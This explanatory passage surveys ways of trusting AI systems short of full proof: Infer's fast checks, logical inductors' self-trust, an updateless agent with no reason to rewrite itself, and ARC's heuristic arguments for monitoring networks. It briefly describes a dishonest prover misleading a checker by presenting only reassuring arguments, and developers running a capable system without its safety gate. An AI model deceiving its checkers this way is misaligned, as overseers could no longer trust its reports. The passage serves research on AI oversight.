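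Facebook uses a check that proves less than full correctness but is fast enough to fit into its programmers' work. Fisher and colleagues report that its tool, Infer, analyzes a change to the company's apps in less than ten minutes, and that programmers can't submit the change until they have dealt with whatever Infer finds. Infer can run this quickly because it rules out only a few kinds of error, such as failing to release a resource. A proof that the whole app was correct would have covered far more, but it would have taken longer than programmers were willing to wait.

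Kleppmann compares the cost of proof with the expected cost of bugs. For a game, a few crashes may well cost less than a proof. For a highly capable AI system, the possible losses are much larger, but so is the benefit of using it. A developer whose gate blocks most outputs may be tempted to run the system without the gate, especially if competitors have no gates. People and AI systems will therefore sometimes have to rely on an agent without a proof, and theorists have studied when this can be reasonable.

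### Trusting beliefs one doesn't yet have

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its future conclusions without a proof that they will be true, if it has reason to expect its future probabilities to be more accurate than its present ones. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that meets this condition. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it continues computing.

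Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The defining condition is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. Demski and colleagues explain that ordinary probability theory requires prices that nobody can exploit, which is too strict for a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out every consequence of its beliefs.

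One result is a self-trust property. Suppose the inductor considers the possibility that it will later give a statement φ a probability above 0.9. Then its present probability for φ, given that possibility, is at least about 0.9. A trader could exploit prices that broke this rule. Let B be the statement "tomorrow's price of φ will be above 0.9", and suppose today's prices are 0.50 for B and 0.30 for "φ and B". The rule requires the second price to be at least 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. The trader acts as follows:

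1. Today, the trader buys one share of "φ and B" for 0.30 and sells 0.9 shares of B for 0.45, which leaves a gain of 0.15.
2. If B turns out to be true, "φ and B" is worth as much as φ, so the trader can sell that share for more than 0.9 and pay the 0.9 owed on B.
3. If B turns out to be false, both shares are worthless and the trader owes nothing.

The trader keeps at least 0.15 either way. If the inductor kept making such mistakes, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the mistakes must eventually stop. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one to avoid problems with sentences that refer to their own probabilities.

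The soundness schema would let an agent conclude that φ is true because T proves it. Self-trust is weaker. It lets an inductor conclude that φ is likely if its later self will think so, and it holds only approximately, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. The inductor can rely on a calculation it hasn't done yet without predicting the answer.

The theorem gives this assurance only in the long run and doesn't say how long that takes. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of a successor with a different design, and it doesn't establish that the agent will act well on them.

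Systems that use probabilities also have blind spots. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system, there is a program that provably finishes with probability at least 0.99, but the system must always abstain on it.

### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would choose not to change its own future decisions. Their agent follows a form of updateless decision theory. For each observation it might make, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from its initial beliefs. Some actions also modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to a later observation.

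Imagine a delivery robot that charges its battery in the morning and chooses a route in the evening. In the morning it could also rewire itself so that it will take the bridge. Suppose that by its own estimates, charging and taking the bridge is worth 6 points, and charging and taking the tunnel is worth 7. It hasn't yet compared the routes, so it doesn't know which one it will take. With Demski and colleagues' assumptions, it can reason as follows:

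1. Charging and rewiring for the bridge is worth 6, the same as charging and then taking the bridge by choice. (The world doesn't reward or punish rewiring as such.)
2. The best combination of charging and a particular route is worth at least 6. In this case it is worth 7.
3. Charging and then taking "whichever route is best in combination with the morning's action" is worth at least as much as the best combination, so at least 7. (The robot has faith in the results of choosing the best.)
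4. That route is also the one the robot's ordinary rule will pick in the evening. (Its separate decisions don't work against each other.)
5. The robot knows that it will follow this rule, so simply charging is worth at least 7. (It knows how it decides.)

Rewiring is therefore no better than leaving the evening's decision alone. The theorem also assumes that each modification fixes only one other response and can't set off further modifications. Given all five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

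The robot reaches this conclusion without knowing which route it will take. As Vinge's principle requires, it relies only on a description of how its later self will choose, and it needs no proof that the choice will turn out well. The result thus gives an agent that uses expected utility the kind of trust in its later self that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff sought for agents that use proofs.

The assumption in step 3 is very strong. The robot does not have to know the route, but it has to value the unknown choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle. They call their results mathematical sketches and consider the limit on modifications severe.

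The theorem also explains only why an agent would stay as it is. The modifications it considers each set a single response, so it doesn't cover a successor with a faster search or a better way of learning, the kind of change that makes self-improvement worthwhile. An agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same might still modify itself. And if the robot's utility leaves out pedestrians, preserving its way of choosing will also preserve that fault.

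### Explanations that fall short of proof

These results concern agents with a known decision rule, and nobody has written down such a rule for a large neural network. Proofs about neural networks are also hard to keep short. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small networks trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the networks worked. A main obstacle was that small errors with no pattern to them added up.

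Suppose a calculation includes 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which makes the size of the total 100. If the signs are independent and random, it will usually be around 1. People might know of no reason for the signs to match but still be unable to prove that they don't.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to make the second kind of estimate rigorous. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formal rules for heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example, the estimate would start at around 1. If someone then showed that all the errors came from one faulty component and had the same sign, the estimate would rise to 100.

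ARC hopes to use such arguments to explain why a network behaves well in training. A monitor could then raise an alarm if the network later produced similar behavior for a different reason. The explanations might also help estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by testing. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests.

A heuristic argument can't simply replace the certificate at a gate, because a dishonest prover could mislead the checker by presenting only the reassuring arguments. The conclusion of a valid proof holds within the model whatever the prover left out, but an estimate of 1 depends on nobody having hidden the faulty component. Anyone who relies on the estimate has to trust the prover's choice of arguments or search for the missing ones independently.

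Practical results are still modest. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. One method extrapolated from the models' internal activity, which is closer to the approach ARC has in mind. Another tested mainly inputs likely to produce that output. Both did better than random testing, but the second gave better estimates. In January 2026, ARC published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge to researchers, because it could not yet fully explain even some of the networks with only a few hundred parameters.
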